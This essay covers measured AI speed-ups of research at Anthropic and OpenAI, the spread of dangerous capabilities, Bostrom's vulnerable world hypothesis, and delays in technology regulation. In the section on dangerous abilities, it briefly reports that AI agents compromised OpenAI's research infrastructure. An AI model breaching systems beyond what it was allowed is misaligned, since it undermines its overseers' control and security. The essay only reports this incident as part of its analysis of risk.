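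Part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks, as researchers learn which ones to hand over. People also still had most of the important ideas. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind its two latest models. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had supplied key insights.

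METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closer to measuring the speed of progress itself, rather than success on tasks, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The public version of the report centers on a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, and it covers some models that Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR's researchers judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

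CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports an estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. Those who made the estimate were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. They found no clear obstacle that would slow progress over the following year, though they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the study.

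Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) lists weaknesses in the estimate that METR's own researchers pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. And outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the public version. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that details of the speed-up could help others go faster too. This worry about an information hazard is reasonable, but the same details are also commercially valuable to Anthropic.

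Other measures give very different results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's researchers considered these polls very weak evidence. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that the extra code is as good as the old code and concluded that each researcher's output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), people who use AI tools reported a larger gain in speed than in the value of their work.

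| Measure | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 12 times | The Indian Express |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 times | Kwa |
| Speed of work, as users of AI tools judge it | 3 times | METR |
| Value of work, as the same users judge it | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times | CNA |
| Growth of OpenAI's capability index | about 1.2 times | *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* |

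The figures mostly shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished result. The last figure compares OpenAI's progress of 16.4 index points a year since August 2025 with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates how much progress has sped up, but it is still far from the figure for Anthropic.

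Bottlenecks explain how individual tasks can speed up much more than the whole job. Suppose AI agents do 55 percent of the work on a new model twelve times as fast, and the other 45 percent takes as long as before. The overall pace then roughly doubles. Even infinitely fast agents could make the whole job only 2.2 times as fast until they learned to do some of the remaining work. In an earlier report with the same title, published in September, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and to become the main limit on progress, along with computing power.

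Readers drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ramez Naam replied in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tidy tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. By his calculation from the companies' own data, agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He added that Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

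This last finding is compatible with METR's, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. But the finding makes METR's 80 percent figure look less secure. The evidence supports a real acceleration in AI research during 2026, probably by less than a factor of two across the leading companies. It doesn't yet show that other sciences have sped up by a similar amount.

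### From discovery to use

A discovery changes little until someone uses it, and the delay varies widely. The Navier–Stokes solution will not change how engineers design aircraft next year, because they already simulate airflow without it. AI tools themselves, however, have spread very fast. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of AI coding agents more than doubled within months of late 2025.

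AI models can also do well on tests long before they do useful work. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that leading models did better on average than human chemists on a chemistry test, but the best systems scored below 20 percent at replicating astrophysics papers.

In medicine the delay is partly deliberate. R&D World also describes a review of more than 500 studies of AI for clinical use. Only 5 percent of the studies used real clinical data, and nearly half relied on exam-style questions. A hospital would learn little from most of them about whether a system helps its patients, so it has good reason to wait.

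This delay gives institutions more time than the rate of discovery suggests. A legislature has to respond to how people use an invention, and that use may come years after the first paper. But people can use some discoveries almost at once. If a programmer finds a new way to break into a computer and writes a program to do it, anyone with a copy can run it the same day.

### How dangerous abilities spread

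For dangerous abilities there is no equivalent of the 4.1 percent a year for publications. There are only individual cases.

A recent case concerns cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's staff found preliminary evidence that its new model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI then restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Weeks earlier, it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. About a month after the August finding, OpenAI introduced the model as GPT-6 Astra, and The Tribune lists cyber operations among the uses it was designed for. The same skill also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, but a month is a very short time to prepare for a new ability.

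Falling prices spread such abilities further. The cost of running a model about as good as the best public one of late 2022 fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in under three years. These figures come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. A small group may therefore be able to afford to automate an attack a few years after only a large organization could, even if research stops. Companies can make models on their own servers refuse dangerous requests, but they can't do this for models people have already downloaded.

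### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse also make the best-known forecast of how far knowledge could accelerate. They think AI will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as people would otherwise make in a hundred. To convey the pace, they imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. People would first walk on the Moon in 1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days.

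Their argument begins with human research effort, which grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that each year AI companies get about 10 times as much work from the same computing power as the year before, and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models on. Together, these make AI research effort grow about 25-fold a year. This barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, total effort grows almost as fast as AI effort.

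Growth in AI research effort could outweigh even the falling productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured, as a rough calculation shows. If human research effort keeps growing by 4 percent a year, it will be about 50 times today's level in a century. Making that century's discoveries in a decade would take ten times the effort at every stage, rising from 10 times today's level at the start of the decade to about 500 times at the end. If AI effort began equal to human effort and grew 25-fold a year, it would pass 10 times today's level within the first year and 500 times within two. Even at fivefold growth, it would pass 500 times in about four years. The calculation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, because human researchers would face the same hard ideas over the century.

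The forecast therefore depends much less on the exact growth rates than on whether AI can do all of a researcher's job, and evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it can. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth a human researcher's day, total effort would have quadrupled, yet the company's capability index was rising only modestly faster than its longer-term trend. The comparison is rough, because most of the agent work was recent and progress takes time to appear in finished models. Still, it shows that AI can work as many hours as people long before it contributes as much to research.

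The forecast also assumes that thinking, rather than equipment or experiments, limits research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that this does not hold in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive, to speed up much less. They also thought the largest AI training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other constraints stopped them, probably within a decade.

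Uneven acceleration could be more dangerous than uniform acceleration. Drug development is slow partly because companies have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and someone who wants to cause harm can skip that step.

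## Why some technologies leave no room for trial and error

Most technologies don't have to pass safety tests as strict as those for medicines, and people usually discover a technology's faults by using it. A locomotive killed a member of the British Parliament at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, but engineers went on building railways and made them much safer. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the physicist David Deutsch both argue that people generally become safer through trial and error, and that trying to rule out every mistake in advance makes them less safe.

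### Learning by making mistakes

Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), contrasted two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them, usually through central regulators who don't let anyone try something until it looks safe. *Resilience* means coping with dangers after they appear. It works best when many people try things separately, fail and adjust. He thought society usually does better with resilience.

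Wildavsky had sketched the argument nine years earlier, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try a technology without a guarantee against error. The steam engine, he wrote, would never have met that demand. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults in earlier ones, so fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered. He argued that guarding against every imaginable danger also uses up resources needed for dangers nobody imagined. The expense drives out small firms too, leaving a few large organizations that respond in the same way and can all be wrong at once. He therefore wanted the country to use many sources of energy, so that it could bear the failure of any one, and said he would limit nuclear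 power if it looked likely to dominate.

Precautions can also create dangers. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that the many safety systems regulators had added to reactors might interfere with one another.

In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, the sociologist James Short (1990) wrote that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. Wildavsky's main evidence was that society keeps getting safer even as people introduce new hazards, so he inferred that new things must add more safety than danger. Short objected that many of these hazards already existed and people discovered them by monitoring public health more closely. Governments did much of that monitoring, which is a form of anticipation, so anticipation deserves some of the credit for the improvement.

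In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. If the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it can permanently prevent it. He calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism" because he takes it to mean avoiding everything that people don't know to be safe. He also rejects blind optimism, which is acting as if one knew that nothing bad will happen. He wants institutions that are good at finding and removing errors.

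Nobody can foresee every problem, so Deutsch thinks the best protection is knowledge general enough to help with unexpected ones. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, he said that a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved the civilizations that plagues and changes in climate destroyed. He also thinks people should be learning faster how to deflect asteroids, including ones that arrive from unexpected directions.

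Both arguments hold only if someone survives the error and can correct it. Wildavsky believed that a system stays stable as a whole because its parts take risks. One company can go bankrupt, for example, and others can learn from its mistake. But he knew that this works only while the damage stays within the part that took the risk. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, concluded that if the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". *Searching for Safety* also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

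Deutsch's version contains the same condition. He writes that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". Even if every problem that physics allows people to solve has a solution, they still have to find it before the problem kills them.

The exception poses a problem for Wildavsky's rule about when to prefer anticipation, because some dangers may be both unpredictable and irreparable. People can't prevent a danger they don't foresee or recover from one that nobody survives. How much this matters depends on whether people are ever likely to invent something with both properties.

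### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent. They also can't un-invent a technology once it exists.

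Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions. Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

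Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. Few other physicists would agree to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose he persuaded the American government to shut every university physics department. Officials could not explain the closures, so the dismissed physicists would speculate, and some would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently.

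After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would lie around for years. In Bostrom's more hopeful scenario, the survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance. In the other, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb. Even then, the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

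The thought experiment shows that people have avoided nuclear destruction partly because uranium happens to be hard to make into a bomb, which was not their doing. When Szilard set out on his walk, he could not have known how hard the bomb would be to make. The thought experiment is not evidence that such an easily made weapon exists.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will at some point gain capabilities that are extremely likely to lead to the devastation of civilization. They can avoid this only by moving far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world order with three features:

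- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

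He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in policing and government. He reasons that even people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the destruction of whole regions.

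With this threshold, the hypothesis could be true even if no existential catastrophe ever occurred. Most people would survive a disaster that just met it, and could in principle learn from it. But in "easy nukes", survivors of the first explosion know exactly what went wrong and still can't stop the next one, so trial and error can fail even when many people survive.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization might survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, which he thinks would take far stronger policing and global governance.

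### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses "easy nukes" to illustrate a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that people willing to devastate civilization (the "apocalyptic residual") will almost certainly use it to do so. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each one has to be to create this vulnerability. If five moderately skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear device in a year, terrorists would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

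He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Deutsch is more optimistic about human nature. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker that Walker hosted, he guessed that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, or about 80 people worldwide. If bombs were easy to make, each of the 80 would have to kill about 15 million people to reach Bostrom's threshold for deaths, more than the population of all but the largest cities. If the weapon were a pathogen that spread by itself, one of them would be enough. Their disagreement about people therefore matters a great deal for the risk from bombs but hardly at all for the risk from the worst pathogens.

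In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors with ordinary motives, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not reliably find, so whichever side attacked could expect retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through almost unharmed. Leaders who wanted peace could then have attacked out of fear that the other side would do so first.

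In Type 2b, many people each do slight damage for an ordinary reason such as money or convenience, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so the world would warm by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. People might see the mistake long before it ruined them, but nobody would gain much by acting alone to correct it. He suggests that a saving of less than 1 percent of annual income could tempt half the world's population into a harmful act of this kind.

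Type 0 is an accident in which people use a technology because they believe its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, unaware of a risk that leads to disaster. In the hypothetical "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. Before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The explosion was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Twelve years earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and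 not in the earlier one.

### How nearly perfect management has to be

Tanny claimed that people must manage powers like nuclear weapons successfully every day for as long as those powers exist. Their chance of doing so depends on the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the 100th power, or about 90 percent. With ten independent risks of that size, that chance falls to about 37 percent.

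The table below compares these two cases with two in which the risk starts at 1 percent a year and then falls. All the numbers are invented.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent, steady | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| Ten steady risks of 0.1 percent | 37% | below 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 percent, halving every 20 years | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 percent, halving after 20 years, then after 40 more, then 80 more, and so on | 70% | 45% | 0 |

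A steady risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe, so Tanny is right about powers whose risk never falls. But people who halve a risk every 20 years have about a 75 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, even though the risk starts ten times as high as the steady risk in the first row and they never eliminate it. The yearly risks add up to only about 29 percent, even over infinite time, and nearly all of that comes in the first century.

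If a risk starts at *h* a year and halves every *T* years, the chance of surviving it forever is roughly *e* to the power −1.44*hT*. Only the product of *h* and *T* matters, so making the risk halve twice as fast helps as much as starting with half the risk. With a starting risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of lasting survival is 75 percent if the risk halves every 20 years, but 49 percent if it halves every 50. The last row of the table shows that a risk can fall forever and still be fatal if each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

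Deutsch would object to putting numbers on such risks. Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe for humanity in the next hundred years. Deutsch answered that such probabilities mean something only when people have a good explanation of the process that produces them, as they do for asteroids from the asteroid belt. The future of civilization depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, so he thinks nobody can calculate its chances. This is a reasonable warning against trusting any particular estimate, but the difference between a risk that stays level and one that keeps halving does not depend on knowing how large either one is.

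Tanny's claim is also too strong because most mistakes in managing a dangerous technology do not cause a catastrophe. The false alarm of June 1980 was a failure of management, and people caught it. If three independent checks each fail one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. People can learn from the errors that one check misses and another catches, so even nuclear weapons leave some room for trial and error.

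But the checks have to be independent. If the same faulty computer supplies all three, they may fail together nearly as often as any one of them fails. Short makes this point against Wildavsky's trust in backup systems, and notes that the parts of large, tightly connected systems are especially likely to fail together. An extra safety system can also make the whole less reliable, as Wildavsky and Nichols worried about reactors.

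People therefore don't need to manage the risk perfectly, but they do need to keep lowering it, which is still demanding. If they got the yearly risk of a nuclear war down to 0.1 percent and then stopped improving, they would have a little more than one chance in three of avoiding one for a thousand years. According to Bostrom, a vulnerability can close if people acquire a technology that makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or if they lose the ability to make the weapon. He suspects that no adequate protection against nuclear weapons may be possible, in which case the world would stay vulnerable to them permanently.

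### Inventions that protect

Deutsch thinks the urn is misleading because inventions also protect people from other inventions. He told Walker that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones left. Someone who takes the urn literally will miss this and assume that every draw has its own chance of being black, so that people who keep drawing must eventually meet with disaster. Deutsch concludes that people should draw faster, and that trying to slow down would be a recipe for both totalitarianism and destruction.

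He is right that the draws are not independent, but his conclusion depends on how much protection each white ball gives. Suppose the first draw has a 1 percent chance of being black. If each white ball makes the next draw 5 percent less likely to be black, people have about an 82 percent chance of never drawing a black one. If each makes the next draw only 1 percent less likely to be black, the chance is about 37 percent. Some useful inventions also make others more dangerous. Cheaper DNA synthesis, for example, helps vaccine developers but also anyone who wants to build a virus.

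Deutsch also appeals to history. Several other human species could create knowledge, and all are extinct. Nearly every earlier civilization has perished too, and he says that none perished from creating too much scientific knowledge. But before 1945 no civilization could have destroyed itself with a scientific discovery, so the record is weak evidence about those that can. Bostrom adds that inventions have destroyed civilizations that did not make them, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas. Deutsch could fairly reply that more knowledge would have helped the people there defend themselves, but that reply is weaker for weapons that nobody knows how to defend against.

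Deutsch also argues that although a few people might work on ways to destroy civilization, far more can work on countermeasures. He admits that too few do so now, for instance against artificial pandemics. Having more defenders helps if a defense exists and they have time to find it, but in the "easy nukes" scenario, even a million might not be enough.

In a conversation with Walker and Pinker, Deutsch came closer to Bostrom's view than his criticism of the urn suggests. He said that countries can build nuclear weapons for a smaller and smaller share of their wealth. Weapons in the hands of what he called the good guys give them decades to suppress hostile states, but eventually they will have to spread Enlightenment values to those states, "otherwise we're doomed". So he too thinks the present arrangement only delays the danger. He differs from Bostrom mainly in expecting people to use the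 time well if they keep learning quickly.

Bostrom proposes several changes to the urn. The balls might have textures that give some clue to their color, so that people could avoid the ones that feel dangerous. Elastic bands might connect some of them, so that pulling out one brings out others. The urn should probably be long and narrow, because people can't reach some inventions before they have made others. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors jostling for gold, glory and citations. This makes the problem harder, because one person who recognizes a bad texture and lets go can't stop the next person from grabbing the ball.

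To meet Deutsch's objection, a white ball would have to be able to alter the color of those still inside, and none of these changes allows that. Bostrom comes closest when he writes that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the destructive ones they protect against. An engineered virus might be a gray ball if people could already make and distribute a new vaccine within weeks, but it would be a black one if they learned to do so ten years after its release.

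## Why laws and agencies fall behind, and how they could act sooner

If they take effect in time, laws can protect people from a dangerous invention, much as other inventions can. But laws often come late, for several reasons.

Some of the slowness is deliberate. In the United States, a bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's signature, and judges can still strike it down. Before an agency issues a detailed rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. These steps make it harder for anyone to abuse the state's power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons, but he writes that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to the "country of geniuses" he expects. Removing these checks to deal with AI would also remove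 them for a government that wants to silence its critics.

Other delays have built up without anyone planning them, and an unnecessary procedure can hold up a law for as long as a constitutional safeguard does. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that decades of added veto points and procedures have hobbled the American government.

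Lawmakers also know less about a new technology than the companies that make it, and sometimes nobody knows enough. According to Amodei, Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but it was unclear what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might well have required the wrong precautions. He writes that in voluntary rules like Anthropic's, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing. A company can rewrite its rules much faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. Anthropic therefore began by supporting transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. It wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers would have better evidence for later laws.

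Waiting for evidence can make a technology harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is the *Collingridge dilemma*. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could not have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by the time anyone could, millions of people depended on driving. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could reverse cheaply, as he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. His advice is useful for power stations, but it doesn't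 help once someone has published a weapon design.

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues called the resulting gap the *pacing problem* in a 2011 book. They argued that it arises because lawmakers write rules for a technology as it stands at the time, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to revise those rules. Ogburn's cultural lag was a delay after each change, whereas here the technology keeps changing while lawmakers are still working on rules for the last version. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026), a study of Singapore, applies the term to consumer devices that read brain signals. As people buy these devices, detailed brain data will come from outside the controlled setting of hospitals and laboratories, and restricting access gets harder as the equipment gets cheaper.

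Finally, some people gain from delay. A safety rule often costs a few companies a lot and gives each member of the public a small benefit, so the companies have more reason to pay lobbyists. When the evidence is uncertain, they can ask for another study. Lobbying can also speed up a law. Anthropic, for example, intends to spend substantial money promoting its own proposal for testing frontier models, which would bind its competitors too.

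### How long the delay lasts

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 the pediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that it was causing severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany within weeks. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had found the safety evidence inadequate and had refused since 1960 to approve the drug.

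Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, but by June 1962 the industry's allies in the Senate had removed much of his bill. In July *The Washington Post* told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective, not just safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

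The American law came 11 months after Lenz's warning. West Germany, which had far more victims, had no comparable law in effect until 1978. Officials in both countries had the same evidence, so the difference in timing was largely political, as it was with workers' compensation in Ogburn's day.

The European Union's AI Act has taken longer than the American drug law, even counting from April 2021, when the European Commission proposed it. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that barely covered them. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its requirements for "high-risk" systems were to apply only from August 2026. These systems do tasks such as analyzing job applications, grading exams and assessing loans (Euronews, 2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies more time.

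According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into products already subject to EU safety laws have until August 2, 2028.

| Case | Warning or proposal | Binding rule | Delay |
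|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | November 1961 | October 1962 | 11 months |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | November 1961 | January 1978 | 16 years |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| White phosphorus matches, United States | 1845 | 1912 | 67 years |

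The last row concerns a disease that rotted the jaws of match workers. Doctors had described it by 1845, and Finland banned the matches that caused it in 1872, but Congress did not impose a prohibitive tax on them until 1912. The delays in the table vary enormously, but there are too few cases to show whether delays are getting longer or shorter.

The EU's delay also shows that passing a law is only part of the work. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. Lobbying also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The EU enacted the delay within eight months of the Commission proposing it, while the Act itself took more than three years. Changing dates is much easier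 than writing a new law, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that negotiators also used the amendment to ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The EU can therefore add a new rule within months when it can attach the rule to an existing law.

### When one shock arrives before people have absorbed the last

A single delay may do limited harm, but delays can overlap. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) describes each new technology as a shock. People find the destructive uses first, because destroying is easier than building, and at first nobody knows how to handle them. Then people adapt their laws, customs and treaties, which absorb the shock, and society mostly enjoys the benefits. For example, the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with nuclear weapons a decade before nuclear power supplied civilian electricity. Nobody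 has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years since those bombings, and nuclear power has caused fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. Gabe and Shimi argue that in recent decades shocks have arrived faster, and the institutions that used to absorb them have become weaker and more rigid.

Slower institutions and faster shocks multiply each other's effect, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each shock adds one unit of disruption, and institutions remove half of the remaining disruption every *H* years. If a shock arrives every *T* years, the average level of disruption settles at about 1.44 × *H* ÷ *T*. With *H* at 10 years and *T* at 20, that is 0.7 units. If shocks arrive every 5 years instead, the average rises to 2.9, and if institutions also take twice as long to halve the disruption, it reaches 5.8. Reforming institutions can therefore make up for faster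 technology.

In this version the disruption rises but levels off. It grows without limit if institutions can absorb only a fixed amount each year and shocks bring more than that. A legislature, for example, may have time for only one major technology law per session. Real governments probably fall somewhere in between. Neither version covers a shock so large that nobody is left to absorb it. Gabe and Shimi believe that continued AI development leads to human extinction by default. Their view requires such a shock, because overlapping delays alone would not cause extinction.

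Their claim that destructive uses come first is doubtful as a general rule. Doctors used X-rays to find bullets and broken bones within months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery in 1895. Nuclear bombs came before nuclear power stations largely because governments at war paid for the bombs. The evidence that institutions are weakening is also mixed. Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* cites surveys that found trust in national institutions has declined since the pandemic. But during the pandemic, regulators authorized a vaccine within 11 months of seeing the virus's genome.

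### Writing the rules before they are needed

The FDA could authorize that vaccine three weeks after the manufacturer applied because it did not have to wait for a new law. Congress had created a power for such emergencies 16 years earlier, in 2004.

A standing rule triggered by a measurement takes the idea further, since officials don't have to decide anything on the day. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Many people suspected automated trading was partly to blame. Within five weeks, regulators approved circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly.

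Amodei proposes that developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to build an AI model be required to submit it to testing. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it indicates danger only indirectly. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years developers could match a model at the threshold with less than 4 percent of the computing power, and the rule would not cover their models. Officials could lower the threshold each year, but then a growing number of harmless models would have to be tested. They could instead base the threshold on what a model can do, but somebody would have to run experiments to find that out, and the developer may prefer a low score.

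*Sunset clauses*, the expiry dates that Frazier suggested for AI laws, are meant to remove rules that turn out to be wrong. But legislators may renew a bad law without much thought or let a good one lapse. In July 2023 the American program that checked chemical plants for protection against terrorists expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection held up the extension. Sunset clauses suit rules that lawmakers aren't sure they need, but they are a poor choice for rules that protect against a lasting danger.

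Licensing puts the burden of acting on the developer. Amodei wants governments to treat frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

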